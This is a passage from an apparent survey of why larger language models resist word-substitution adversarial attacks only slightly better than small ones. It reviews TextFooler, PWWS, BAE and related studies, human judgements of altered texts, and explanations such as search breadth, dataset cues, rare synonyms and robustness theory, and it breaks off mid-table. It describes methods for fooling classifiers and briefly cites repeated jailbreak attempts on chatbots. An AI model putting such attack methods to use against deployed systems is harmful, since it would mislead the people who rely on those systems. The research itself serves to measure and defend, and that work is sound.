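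Screening accounts for much of the gap. The fall from 27.5% to 9.1% implies that the review removed roughly three-quarters of the successful synonym changes. If the review was too strict, the true rate is higher. The reviewers were language models, and on a sample of 52 texts their verdicts matched Claude Opus 5.5's only about three-quarters of the time. The search also stopped once it found a convincing flip, without checking whether the text would pass review. An attacker who checked the meaning during the search could have rejected a bad text and continued.

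Screening cannot be the whole explanation, because even the unscreened 27.5% is far below BERT's 85%. The query budget probably contributed, since Hu and colleagues allowed 256 queries per question, while TextFooler used an average of 1,134 per film review.

The task may also have made Jev harder to fool. The sentiment of a review depends on the author's choice of words, and a slightly weaker adjective can change the label of a borderline review. Many of Jev's questions depend instead on facts that stay the same when the question is reworded. One customer asked, "How many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?", and Jev had to decide what a complete answer should provide, which was a limit. The word-level attack changed "How" to "In what manner", which made the question ungrammatical, but Jev still chose the limit with full confidence.

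Weak models did not consistently do much worse than stronger ones on the same texts. Von answered only 55.3% of the original questions correctly, but it lost just 3.3% of those correct answers to word changes. The 1-billion-parameter jevhome-ettin lost 8.4%, slightly less than Open-Jev-9B. These results suggest that the low rates come mainly from the screening and the task rather than from better models. The evidence is weak, because a direct search might have exposed much larger differences between the models. To measure how much the models contribute, researchers would need to run the same search, with the same review, against a fine-tuned BERT and several sizes of one decision model.

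## Whether the altered sentences keep their original label

One item in MNLI pairs the sentence "Vrenna looked it and smiled" with a second sentence saying that she wore a pleased expression. The second follows from the first. An attack replaced "smiled" with "shuddered", and the classifier DeBERTa-v3-Base changed its answer to "contradiction". Most readers would also answer "contradiction", but the usual count records this as a successful attack because the model's answer no longer matches the original label.

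Larger models may be better at detecting when a substituted word changes the correct label. If they are, the usual count treats some of their correct predictions as errors and understates how much resistance they have gained. The size of the understatement depends on how often attacks change the correct label.

### A stricter count of successful attacks

The example comes from *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, in which Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models. These were five sizes of T5 (60 million to 11 billion parameters), six of OPT (125 million to 13 billion), four of GPT-2 (up to 1.6 billion), and two each of RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3. They fine-tuned each model on MNLI and on AGNews, a news topic dataset, and measured attack success on 100 items from each dataset. Of the attacks, TextFooler, PWWS and BAE work on whole words, DeepWordBug edits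 letters, and TextBugger does both.

Gupta and colleagues added two conditions to the usual definition of success. An attack succeeds only if

f(x′) ≠ y, and y(x′) = y, and d(x′) = "real",

where f(x′) is the model's answer to the altered text x′, y is the original label, y(x′) is the correct label of the altered text, and d(x′) is the verdict of a detector that tries to tell attacks from ordinary texts. GPT-4 supplied the correct labels. The detector was a separate BERT-base classifier, which the researchers had trained on ordinary items and on versions of them altered by TextFooler. It wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MNLI items and 0.8% of AGNews items.

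Under the stricter count, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. Most of that fall is probably due to the detector. TextFooler changed the correct label of about 40% of MNLI texts on average. If the share was similar for GPT-2 XL, removing those texts would leave a success rate of 55% to 60%. The detector must then have removed about 50 points more, or roughly nine in ten of the remaining successes, which is unsurprising because it was trained on TextFooler's output.

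The 6% therefore applies to GPT-2 XL with a detector screening its inputs. TextFooler also searched without taking the detector into account, and an attacker who knew about it could look for texts that fooled both models. The detector did fairly well on unfamiliar attacks, catching 40% to 84% of the valid MNLI texts from each attack except BAE, which got past it more often. DeepWordBug's success rate on MNLI fell the least of the five attacks, but still by 51.5 points.

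### How often the label changed

The 40% figure is an average over the 19 models and applies to TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger on MNLI. The share was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug, whose misspellings people can usually understand. On AGNews, the share ranged from 11% to 32%.

Changing the topic of a news item by swapping words is hard. In a cricket report, PWWS turned "Dwayne Smith is suffering from a shoulder problem" into "Dwayne metalworker is brook from a berm job". The new sentence is nonsense, but GPT-4 still labelled the item as sport, and the attacked model's switch to science and technology was a real mistake. In MNLI, a single word can determine the correct label. BAE changed "Don't speak until they all leave", which was paired with "Do not talk", to "please speak until they all leave". GPT-2 Medium and GPT-4 both labelled the new pair a contradiction.

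Gupta and colleagues estimate GPT-4's error rate as a judge at 10% to 20%. One of them labelled 100 of TextFooler's MNLI texts by hand and found 35 too garbled or ambiguous to label. GPT-4's labels matched the researcher's on 80% of the other 65. On AGNews, they matched on 98.9%.

Errors of this size inflate the 40%, because GPT-4 will sometimes give a new label to a text whose correct label is unchanged. Suppose it errs at a rate e and its errors fall equally on the two wrong labels. The true share of changed labels, r, then satisfies

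0.40 = (1 − r)e + r(1 − e/2),

which gives 35% for an error rate of 10% and 29% for 20%. Some of these errors are disputes about the dataset itself. In one pair about a treaty that served as bait, DeepWordBug only misspelled "bait" as "bjit", yet GPT-4 answered "contradiction" where the dataset has "neutral". It might well have given the same answer before the typo.

However, 40% may be too low an estimate of failed attacks, given the 35 unusable texts. A text that no careful reader can label is not a fair test, even if GPT-4 happens to choose the original label.

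Gupta and colleagues describe the usual success rate as high across the models, which leaves little room for a conclusion about size, and they draw none. In another study, TextFooler succeeded on 95.1% of MNLI items against BERT. That is almost exactly its rate against GPT-2 XL, although even the large version of BERT has only about a fifth as many parameters.

Gupta and colleagues found that larger models generally did better on CheckLists, whose correct answers people had fixed in advance. CheckLists are sets of simple items, each of which tests one skill, such as handling negation or ignoring an irrelevant change. All 19 models scored above 89% on an ordinary test of spotting duplicate questions, but their CheckList scores went as low as 51%, for the smallest OPT. The gains from size levelled off, and newer 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Tülu 2 models did no better than T5-11B.

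### Why a substitute changes the answer

Much of the change in meaning comes from the lists of candidate words. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 AGNews texts that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. Of the 26,600 words PWWS replaced, only 20.2% got a synonym in the right sense. Another 75.4% got a synonym of a different sense of the word, and most of the rest got a different form of the same word.

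WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS combines the lists, so it can pick a synonym for the wrong sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" would be a fair replacement for "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another sense. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, Hewlett-Packard "has bought" a company becomes Hewlett-Packard "has corrupt" a company, presumably because "buy" can also mean "bribe".

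Other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee found that lists of 30 words from the adjusted vectors that TextFooler uses contained about 1.2 WordNet synonyms on average, of which 0.2 had the right sense. Lists from BERT had 0.4 to 0.7 synonyms and occasionally an antonym.

These counts probably overstate the number of bad replacements. A program assigned each word's sense, and WordNet separates senses so finely that a synonym from a neighbouring sense is often acceptable. A good replacement may also be missing from WordNet. Still, the lists clearly contain many words that a careful editor would reject.

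The search makes it more likely that the correct label changes, because it picks the candidate word that most reduces the model's confidence in the original label. In a good classifier, a word that changes the correct label should reduce that confidence. If the list contains one true synonym and several words that alter the meaning, a greedy attack will therefore tend to pick a word that alters the meaning. This tendency should be stronger in models that are more sensitive to meaning.

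### What human readers made of the altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest human test, reported in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* They showed 378 people film and business reviews of up to 50 words, including texts that nine word-level attacks had altered to fool DistilBERT. Readers marked each text as positive or negative without seeing the original. They chose the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

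The attacks differed greatly. The table shows four of them alongside results from *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021). Hauser, Meng and colleagues took single word replacements from attacks on BERT, showed them to readers in context, and asked whether each preserved the meaning.

| Attack | Altered reviews given their original label | Single replacements judged to keep the meaning |
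|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 7% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 3% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the values differ widely. Readers seldom thought that TextFooler had preserved the meaning, yet they labelled the reviews it altered almost as accurately as unaltered ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. For example, "riveting" and "gripping" differ in meaning, but a reader would label the review positive with either word.

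A fall in readers' accuracy can have two causes. If an alteration reverses the sentiment, readers will mostly give the new label. If it makes the text unreadable, they will guess and be right half the time. The small fall for TextFooler would fit about 4% of reviews reversing or 7% becoming unreadable. BAE's would fit 43% reversing or 86% becoming unreadable. (Dyrmishi and colleagues chose texts evenly across rates of word change up to 40%, so heavily altered texts may be more common in their sample than in a typical attack.)

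Hauser and colleagues went on to estimate how many whole attacks preserve the meaning. They treated an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid:

P(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q is the share of valid replacements. With q at 24%, an attack that replaces two words has a 6% chance of being valid, and one that replaces three has about a 1% chance. By this estimate, 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT fail to preserve the meaning.

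The formula assumes that each replacement is good or bad independently of the others. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate favour the attacks, since readers probably tolerate several changes in one sentence less well than one. But good replacements may cluster in texts whose words have many close synonyms. If they always occurred together, the valid share for TextFooler could be nearer 24% than 4%. The estimate concerns changes in meaning, not changes in label. On AGNews, one of the two datasets Hauser and colleagues used, GPT-4 assigned a different label to at most about a third of the altered texts.

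In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also had readers rate whether the changes preserved meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from genetic search averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's answer changed from positive to negative. The new answer seems reasonable for the altered text.

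Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until readers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They raised the minimum similarity between an original word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on all five datasets. On MNLI, it fell from 95.1% to 14.8%.

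That fall overstates how many of the original attacks were bad, because tighter limits also remove good replacements. Hauser and colleagues point out that readers accepted many words that these thresholds would exclude. They also tried a smaller correction, which was to make TextFooler compare each new version of a text with the original. The standard program compares it with the version just before, so the text can drift away from the original in small steps. With the correction, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AGNews and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

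### The case for the attacks

Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves both the meaning and the label people would give. Results from Dyrmishi and colleagues support the claim about labels for short reviews, but results from Gupta and colleagues contradict it for MNLI. The original evidence was thin, since Dyrmishi and colleagues list only two human judges for the TextFooler study and three for BERT-Attack. Morris and colleagues add that participants in such studies are often asked whether two texts are "similar", and may say yes when only a few words differ, even if the meanings are different.

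Wang and colleagues offer the strongest evidence that altered sentences keep their original label. Readers' accuracy on Yelp reviews fell only from 95.6% to 93.9% after SemAttack changed the text. They kept SemAttack's lists of candidate words short to preserve meaning, whereas BERT-Attack considers up to 48 words at each position and sometimes picks an antonym.

The test was easy, however, because the only wrong label offered was usually the most opposite star rating. Readers could choose the original label without noticing that a two-star review now sounded like a three-star one, a change that would count as a success in an untargeted attack. A fall of 1.7 points is also too small to measure reliably with only 50 altered reviews. Still, the result makes it unlikely that SemAttack often reverses the sentiment of a Yelp review.

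Attacks on inference tasks can keep most labels if they make safer changes to the text, such as adding grammatical mistakes. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) describes attacks of this kind on BERT. Two of the researchers gave the same answer before and after the attack on 87.5% of MNLI items. That is close to the 92% agreement among MNLI's original annotators and far above the roughly 60% of labels that GPT-4 judged unchanged after TextFooler attacks.

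Przybyła and colleagues checked the 20 highest-scoring altered texts in each of the four tasks in BODEGA, their misinformation benchmark. All came from BERT-Attack's untargeted attacks on the BiLSTM. They judged that 82.5% kept enough of their meaning, while the rest had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. The sample favours the attack, since a high score requires high measured similarity to the original.

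Of the 14 bad texts, eight were among the 20 rumours and five among the 20 fact-checking items. One was a hyperpartisan article, and none were propaganda sentences. In one fact-checking item, BERT-Attack changed the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to say 1987, while the evidence still said 1986. A classifier that then rejects the claim is correct. In a long partisan article, the attack moved a military victory from east to south Aleppo, but the article was still partisan.

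### What changed labels hide in a comparison of sizes

Let c be the share of altered texts with a new correct label. Let a be how often a model gives the new label on those texts, and b how often it is fooled on the others. If the model otherwise keeps its original answer, the measured success rate is

S = c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose that word substitution changes the correct label of 40% of the texts. A small model predicts the new label for 80% of these texts and is fooled on 80% of the rest, so the attack's measured success rate is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 80 = 80%. A large model predicts the new label for 95% of the changed texts and is fooled on only 60% of the rest, so the measured rate is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. The large model is fooled 20 percentage points less often on texts that keep their label, but the measured success rate is only six points lower.

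The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of changed labels.

| Texts with a new label | Small model | Large model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 13 points |
| 40% | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 60% | 80% | 81% | −1 point |

The gain disappears when about 57% of the texts have new labels, and above that share the better model looks worse. Discarding the texts with new labels would restore the full 20 points.

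In a direct attack, the share of altered texts whose correct label has changed can differ between the two models. If a model resists the first few true synonyms, the program keeps replacing words, and each further replacement could change the correct label. If the label changed in 40% of the small model's texts and 57% of the large model's, both would have a measured success rate of 80%. No study described here compares label changes across model sizes, so the extent of this effect in practice is unknown.

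BODEGA's untargeted results fit the pattern. Gemma 7B looked more vulnerable than BERT on fact-checking and very slightly more vulnerable on rumours, the two tasks where many labels changed. It looked less vulnerable on propaganda and hyperpartisan news, where almost no labels changed. This is only suggestive, because there are just four tasks and the texts that Przybyła and colleagues checked came from attacks on the BiLSTM.

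Changed labels are a less convincing explanation for the near-equal results of SemAttack's two DeBERTa models. If both models predict the new labels equally often, scoring against the original labels shrinks a real difference between them but cannot remove it. With 40% of labels changed, the larger model would have to predict the new labels 30 points more often than the smaller one to hide a 20-point gain. That seems unlikely for two models with almost the same accuracy on unaltered SNLI items. With 60% changed, a 13-point lead would be enough, which is more plausible but still large.

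One can also overestimate how well large models follow new labels. Contrast sets test this skill directly. Experts make them by editing test items slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B on contrast sets for a range of tasks and counted how often it got every version of an item right. Except on film reviews, this happened much less often than it got the original item right. An 11-billion-parameter model may thus fairly often keep its old answer when it should change it, and the usual count would then include those cases as resisted attacks.

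Changed labels cannot account for the errors that remain after screening. DeBERTa-Large got 25% to 37% of Adversarial GLUE's word-level items wrong, even though human annotators had confirmed their labels. On texts that had passed JevAdvBench's review, the open decision models' performance did not clearly rise or fall with size.

Some of the failures that remain under the tightened limits are clear errors by the model. In one, TextFooler changed "film" to "films" in a review that advised readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack instead, and BERT then classified the review as positive.

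## Proposed explanations for the small gain

No study has established why larger models gain so little resistance to word substitution. Przybyła and colleagues say their misinformation benchmark does not explain the small gain and leave the question to future research. Some substitutions change a text's correct label, which may hide part of the gain, but the errors that remain after screening out these texts are still unexplained.

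Most of the proposed explanations come from research on why neural networks in general are easy to fool, and much of that research used images. The explanations are largely compatible. An attack succeeds if the model misjudges even one of the altered texts that the attacking program tries. Larger models might therefore be only slightly more resistant because the program tries so many texts, or because larger models misjudge nearly as many of them as smaller models do.

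### Many attempts, one success

Suppose a model misjudges each altered version of a text with probability p, independently of the others. It gets one version right with probability 1 − p and all N versions right with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker needs only one error, so the attack succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A 20-word text with ten synonyms per word has 20 × 10 = 200 versions with one word changed. Its 190 pairs of words each have 10 × 10 synonym combinations, which gives 19,000 versions with two words changed. An attacker who may change up to two words can therefore choose from 19,200 versions.

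| Chance of error per version (p) | Attack success, 200 versions | Attack success, 19,200 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 85% |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 17% |

Halving a model's error rate on altered texts from 2% to 1% would be a large improvement by ordinary standards, but it would lower the attack's success rate over 200 versions by only 11 points. Over 19,200 versions, the success rate would hardly change until errors became rarer than one in 1,000.

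Long texts have far more possible word-substituted versions than short ones. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) gives a median of 10^31 for IMDB film reviews. No program can try more than a tiny fraction of these, so an attack's success depends on its search method as well as the number of versions.

There is some direct evidence that extra attempts help the attacker. In tests of the decision model Jev, the share of flipped decisions rose from 0.8% with one proposal per attack to 13.4% with the full search. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in passages given to GPT-2. At each position, their program tried a shortlist of replacements and kept the one that most increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. The loss was 8.91 with one candidate and 11.65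 with 100. Each extra candidate added about 0.22 to the loss at first, but only 0.01 between 50 and 100 candidates.

Przybyła and colleagues also argue that attacks making local changes beat SCPN, which paraphrases the whole text, because they produce more candidates. Their figures only partly support this. SCPN changed the classifier's label on 82% of news articles with about 12 queries each, while TextFooler did so on 77% with about 790. SCPN scored badly on the benchmark mainly because its paraphrases barely resembled the originals.

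### When errors are not independent

The formula is unreliable because real errors cluster. A classifier that relies heavily on the word "gripping" may go wrong whichever synonym replaces it. If the ten synonyms for each word always succeed or fail together, the 200 versions give the attacker only 20 separate chances. With p at 1%, the success rate is then 18% instead of 87%.

Errors also cluster by text, since some reviews are borderline and others are emphatic. If half the texts have a p of 2% and the model classifies every version of the other half correctly, the average p is still 1%, but an attack that tries 200 versions of each text succeeds on only 49% of texts. For a given average p, uneven error rates always lower average success, because 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens out as p rises.

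Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out how success grows with the number of attempts when p varies between items. They used data on models' repeated attempts at mathematical problems and on repeated attempts to get chatbots to answer harmful requests. On each item, the chance of failing every time shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average of this chance over all items usually fell much more slowly, because a few items had a tiny p and remained unsolved after many attempts. If the density of items near p = 0 is roughly proportional to p^(b−1), the share still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b).

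This suggests that a real gain from size could look small under word-substitution attacks that make many attempts. Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is spread evenly across texts between 0 and 2% for a small model and between 0 and 1% for a large one. With 200 independent attempts, the small model resists on 24% of texts and the large one on 43%. With 2,000 attempts, they resist on 2.5% and 5%. The large model is still twice as likely to resist, but the gap has shrunk from 19 points to 2.5. A gain would remain after any number of attempts only if size left some texts with no version that fools the model. This may have happened when T5 became much harder to attack on news topics.

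Clustering gives less protection against a guided search, which does not draw versions at random. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), shows why with image classifiers. Suppose all the errors near an image lie on the far side of a flat boundary. If random noise of size σ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error is at a distance of

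d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. For small colour images with 3,072 values each, noise with σ = 0.1 moves a typical image by 5.54. An error rate of 1% then puts the nearest error only 0.23 away, and an attack can reach it by moving straight towards the boundary. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.1% moves the nearest error only about 50% further away. Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers came close to this formula. Words allow only discrete jumps, so the distances do not carry over to text, but a guided search can exploit a cluster of errors there too.

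The search argument does not show that larger models make fewer errors on altered texts. Researchers could test this by measuring p for each text with random permitted substitutions, using several sizes of one model. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) offers a statistical method for estimating how common harmful substitutions are. If p fell as model size increased but long searches still usually succeeded, the number of attempts would be a good explanation for the small gain. If p did not fall, the cause would have to be what the models learn.

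### Cues that predict a label without carrying its meaning

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for being right on average. It makes no distinction between a clue that a person would recognise and one that merely happens to go with the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature f, which is any number computed from the input x, as useful if

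E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where y is the label, coded as +1 or −1, and E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Useful features that fail this condition are "non-robust". They help on ordinary test items, and an attacker can turn them against the classifier.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They altered each training image very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a new classifier trained on these images got 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test images right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In another version, they gave all images from the same class the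 same wrong label, so that a classifier relying on the visible content would learn the wrong answers. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

Language datasets contain cues of a more familiar kind. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair in SNLI and MNLI, and the label describes how it relates to the first. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It picked the right label for 67.0% of SNLI items and about 53% of MNLI items, whereas always choosing the most common label would be right for about 35%. If the classifier guessed at random among the three labels whenever it had no cue, about half of SNLI's items and three in ten of MNLI's contained a cue it could use.

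The cues came from the workers' habits. Negative words such as "nobody" and "never" were associated with contradiction. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with sentences that followed from the first, because replacing "dogs" with "animals" is a safe way to write such a sentence. A program that changes "There are animals outdoors" to "There are creatures outdoors" keeps the meaning but removes a cue.

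Three inference networks, all older than BERT, relied heavily on these cues. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others. A larger model would not obviously rely on the cues less, since ordinary training rewards it just as much for using a cue that works. Its size could even help it pick up fainter cues.

This explanation suits inference tasks better than film reviews. "Riveting" and "dull" are good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, so a classifier that uses them has not learned a meaningless shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues also say that non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples.

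Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that some altered images exploit no feature of the data. They trained four more copies of an attacked image classifier from different random starting points and compared the copies' average answers on the original and altered images. If those answers also changed, the attack had probably used a cue that training on those data reliably teaches. If they did not, the attack had exploited a weakness specific to the attacked model. Many successful attacks exploited such weaknesses when the permitted change to the image was very small, but most used shared cues when it was larger.

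The same method would work on text. Researchers could train several copies of each model in a size series and check whether texts that fool one copy also fool the others. Texts that exploit cues from the dataset should fool most copies at every size, while texts that exploit a blind spot should fool only the copy that has it.

They could also fine-tune the series on data with the cues removed or balanced and see whether size then helps more. *HypoNLI* (2020) tries one such method, down-sampling examples that contain telltale patterns. But Gururangan and colleagues warn that filtering can create new cues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word only in examples with other labels, so it would become evidence against contradiction.

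### Rare replacement words

Common words have rarer synonyms, and rare words appear too seldom in the training data for a model to learn their meanings well. An attack could exploit this by replacing common words with rare synonyms.

Attacks do tend to replace words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) counted how often words occurred in the data used to fine-tune RoBERTa. On IMDB, PWWS's replacements were typically about 12 times rarer than the words they replaced, or seven times rarer excluding replacements that never occurred in those data. The pattern also held for genetic search and on SST-2.

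In one of these, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa's answer went from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. (A reader might well agree that an odoriferous comedy is a bad one.)

Mozes and colleagues then built a defence that replaces rare words with more common words of similar meaning. On IMDB texts altered by PWWS, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. It lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on unaltered reviews and by 1.8 points on unaltered SST-2 sentences. The improvement does not prove that rarity caused the errors. In the romantic comedy example, the defence put "smart" and "sweet" back, which would have worked whatever the reason for the attack's success.

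Two other attacks in the same study provide a better test. Both replaced randomly selected words with WordNet synonyms. One picked each synonym at random, and the other picked the one that most changed RoBERTa's confidence in the correct label. The two attacks' replacements were almost equally rare, as the table shows for IMDB.

| Choice of synonym | Typical rarity compared with the original word | RoBERTa's accuracy |
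|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 93.4% |
| Random | 67 times rarer | 87.3% |
| Most harmful to the model | 55 times rarer | 41.5% |

Rare synonyms chosen at random lowered accuracy by about six points, and choosing them by their effect on the model lowered it by another 46 points. Rarity alone therefore explains little of the damage. The result better supports the search argument, because the attacks used the same kind of synonyms but differed in how the synonyms were chosen.

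Rarity could still make a replacement more likely to do harm. Mozes and colleagues limited the attacks to replacements about as common as the original words, which made the attacks much weaker. But this also left fewer candidates, so the attacks may have weakened because they had fewer attempts. A fair comparison would give two attacks the same number of candidates per word, at the same similarity, but use common words for one and rare words for the other.

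The explanation also suggests that the amount of training text matters more than the number of parameters, since a word like "odoriferous" will appear more often in a larger pretraining corpus, whatever the model's size. In Turbal and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa-large was harder to attack than BERT-large, which is about the same size but was pretrained on much less text. This result is consistent with the explanation, although RoBERTa's training differed in other ways too.

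### Weaknesses that different models share

Larger and newer models often learn from much of the same pretraining text as older ones, and researchers then fine-tune them on the same labelled examples. Many also split rare words into pieces in similar ways. Models that differ in size or architecture may therefore have similar weaknesses.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images whose labels matched only the slight alterations that had fooled another network. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial images made for that network. This suggests that attacks transfer when two models have learned the same fragile features.

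*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) measured how often texts that fooled one classifier also fooled another. The baseline was the transfer rate between two copies of the same classifier trained from different random starts. The study then varied one property of the classifiers at a time. Differences in tokenisation, the way a model divides text into units, moved the transfer rate furthest from the baseline, by 3 to 29 points depending on the attack and dataset. Differences in architecture moved it by 2 to 20 points, and differences in capacity by only 1 to 7.

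A classifier with more capacity had almost the same weaknesses as a second copy of the original. This agrees well with the transfer tests on DeBERTa, where texts made against BERT fooled the larger model about as often as the smaller one. The DeBERTa result fits less well with the idea that tokenisation is important, because the larger model's new vocabulary should then have made transfer harder, and it did not.

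Shared weaknesses explain the small gain less well for direct attacks. A direct attack searches against the larger model itself, so it can exploit any error, including one that no other model makes. If the larger model had fewer weaknesses overall, a direct attack should become harder, even if other models shared all the weaknesses that remained.

Models trained on the same task also differ; for example, DeBERTa-Large scored 27 points above BERT-Large on the human-checked texts of Adversarial GLUE. To find out how much the data matter, researchers could train one architecture on two separate sets of text and two architectures on the same set, then compare how often attacks transfer within each pair. If shared text is responsible, attacks should transfer more often between the two architectures trained on the same text than between the two models with the same architecture trained on different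 text.

### Smooth functions need many parameters

Other research suggests that larger models should be more resistant to attack. A classifier is easier to defend if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input, and it is low for smooth functions.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Their theorem covers a model f with P parameters and n training examples, each made up of d numbers. It assumes that:

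- the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large
- the inputs come from a distribution with "isoperimetry", or a mixture of such distributions, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs
- the labels contain random noise with variance σ² above zero
- the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε.

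With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant is then at least

(ε/σ) × √(nd/P).

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Isoperimetry makes its output almost constant across the data, so its chance of fitting n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly e^P functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(P − nd/L²), which is tiny unless P is at least about nd/L².

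With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, nd is one million. Ignoring the factor ε/σ, the minimum Lipschitz constant is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and 1 for a model with a million.

The theorem sets only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so enough parameters are necessary for a smooth fit but do not guarantee one. For suitable data, Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with about nd parameters by placing a small bump at each training example. Ordinary training has no term that rewards smoothness, so it may well settle on a much rougher function of the same size. This would explain how a model could have enough parameters to resist attacks and still be vulnerable to them.

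It is hard to tell whether fine-tuned language models are near the limit. IMDB reviews average 279 words, and BERT-base represents each word piece with 768 numbers, so d is about 214,000 if every word is one piece. With 25,000 training reviews, nd is about 5 billion, far above BERT-base's 110 million parameters and below T5's 11 billion. But real data usually vary in far fewer than d directions. If the effective dimension were 100 times smaller, nd would be about 54 million and BERT-base would have enough parameters.

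Bubeck and Sellke's similar estimate for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, was between 1 and 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with networks trained to resist attacks, accuracy under attack rose sharply at about 200,000 parameters and was still improving at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) later dropped the assumption about the inputs and required only that they lie in a bounded region. It proved a second minimum, of order n^(1/d), that applies however many parameters a model has. If the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the dimension, no smooth function fits the data.

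There is also a gap between fitting training examples smoothly and resisting attacks on new ones, which Bubeck and Sellke call a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the two through bounds on how complex a set of functions is. Their results again give only a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, so they do not guarantee that a large model will be robust.

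One result from language models suggests that the number of parameters is not the main limit. Only the parameters that fine-tuning adjusts count towards P, and LoRA adjusts far fewer than full fine-tuning. If both methods fit the labels equally closely, the theorem's minimum should therefore be much higher with LoRA. Yet in Yang and colleagues' tests on IMDB, the attack was almost equally successful against both.

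Varying the amount of fine-tuning data would further test whether a shortage of parameters is the explanation. The theorem's minimum grows with the square root of n, so quadrupling the number of examples should double it. If attacks did not become easier with more data, a shortage of parameters would be an unlikely explanation. The theorem may not apply to many fine-tuned models, because developers often stop training before a model fits the noise in its labels.

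### Chosen and random replacements at the same positions

Chan and colleagues' study comes closest to separating the effect of searching for harmful replacements from a model's general sensitivity to altered text. They used 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and six models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. At each randomly selected position, they substituted the most harmful of 50 tokens shortlisted using gradients. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions, so the two sets of texts differed only in the replacement tokens.

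| Model | Parameters | Loss, random (5% changed) | Loss, chosen (5% changed) | Gap at 5% | Gap at 30% |
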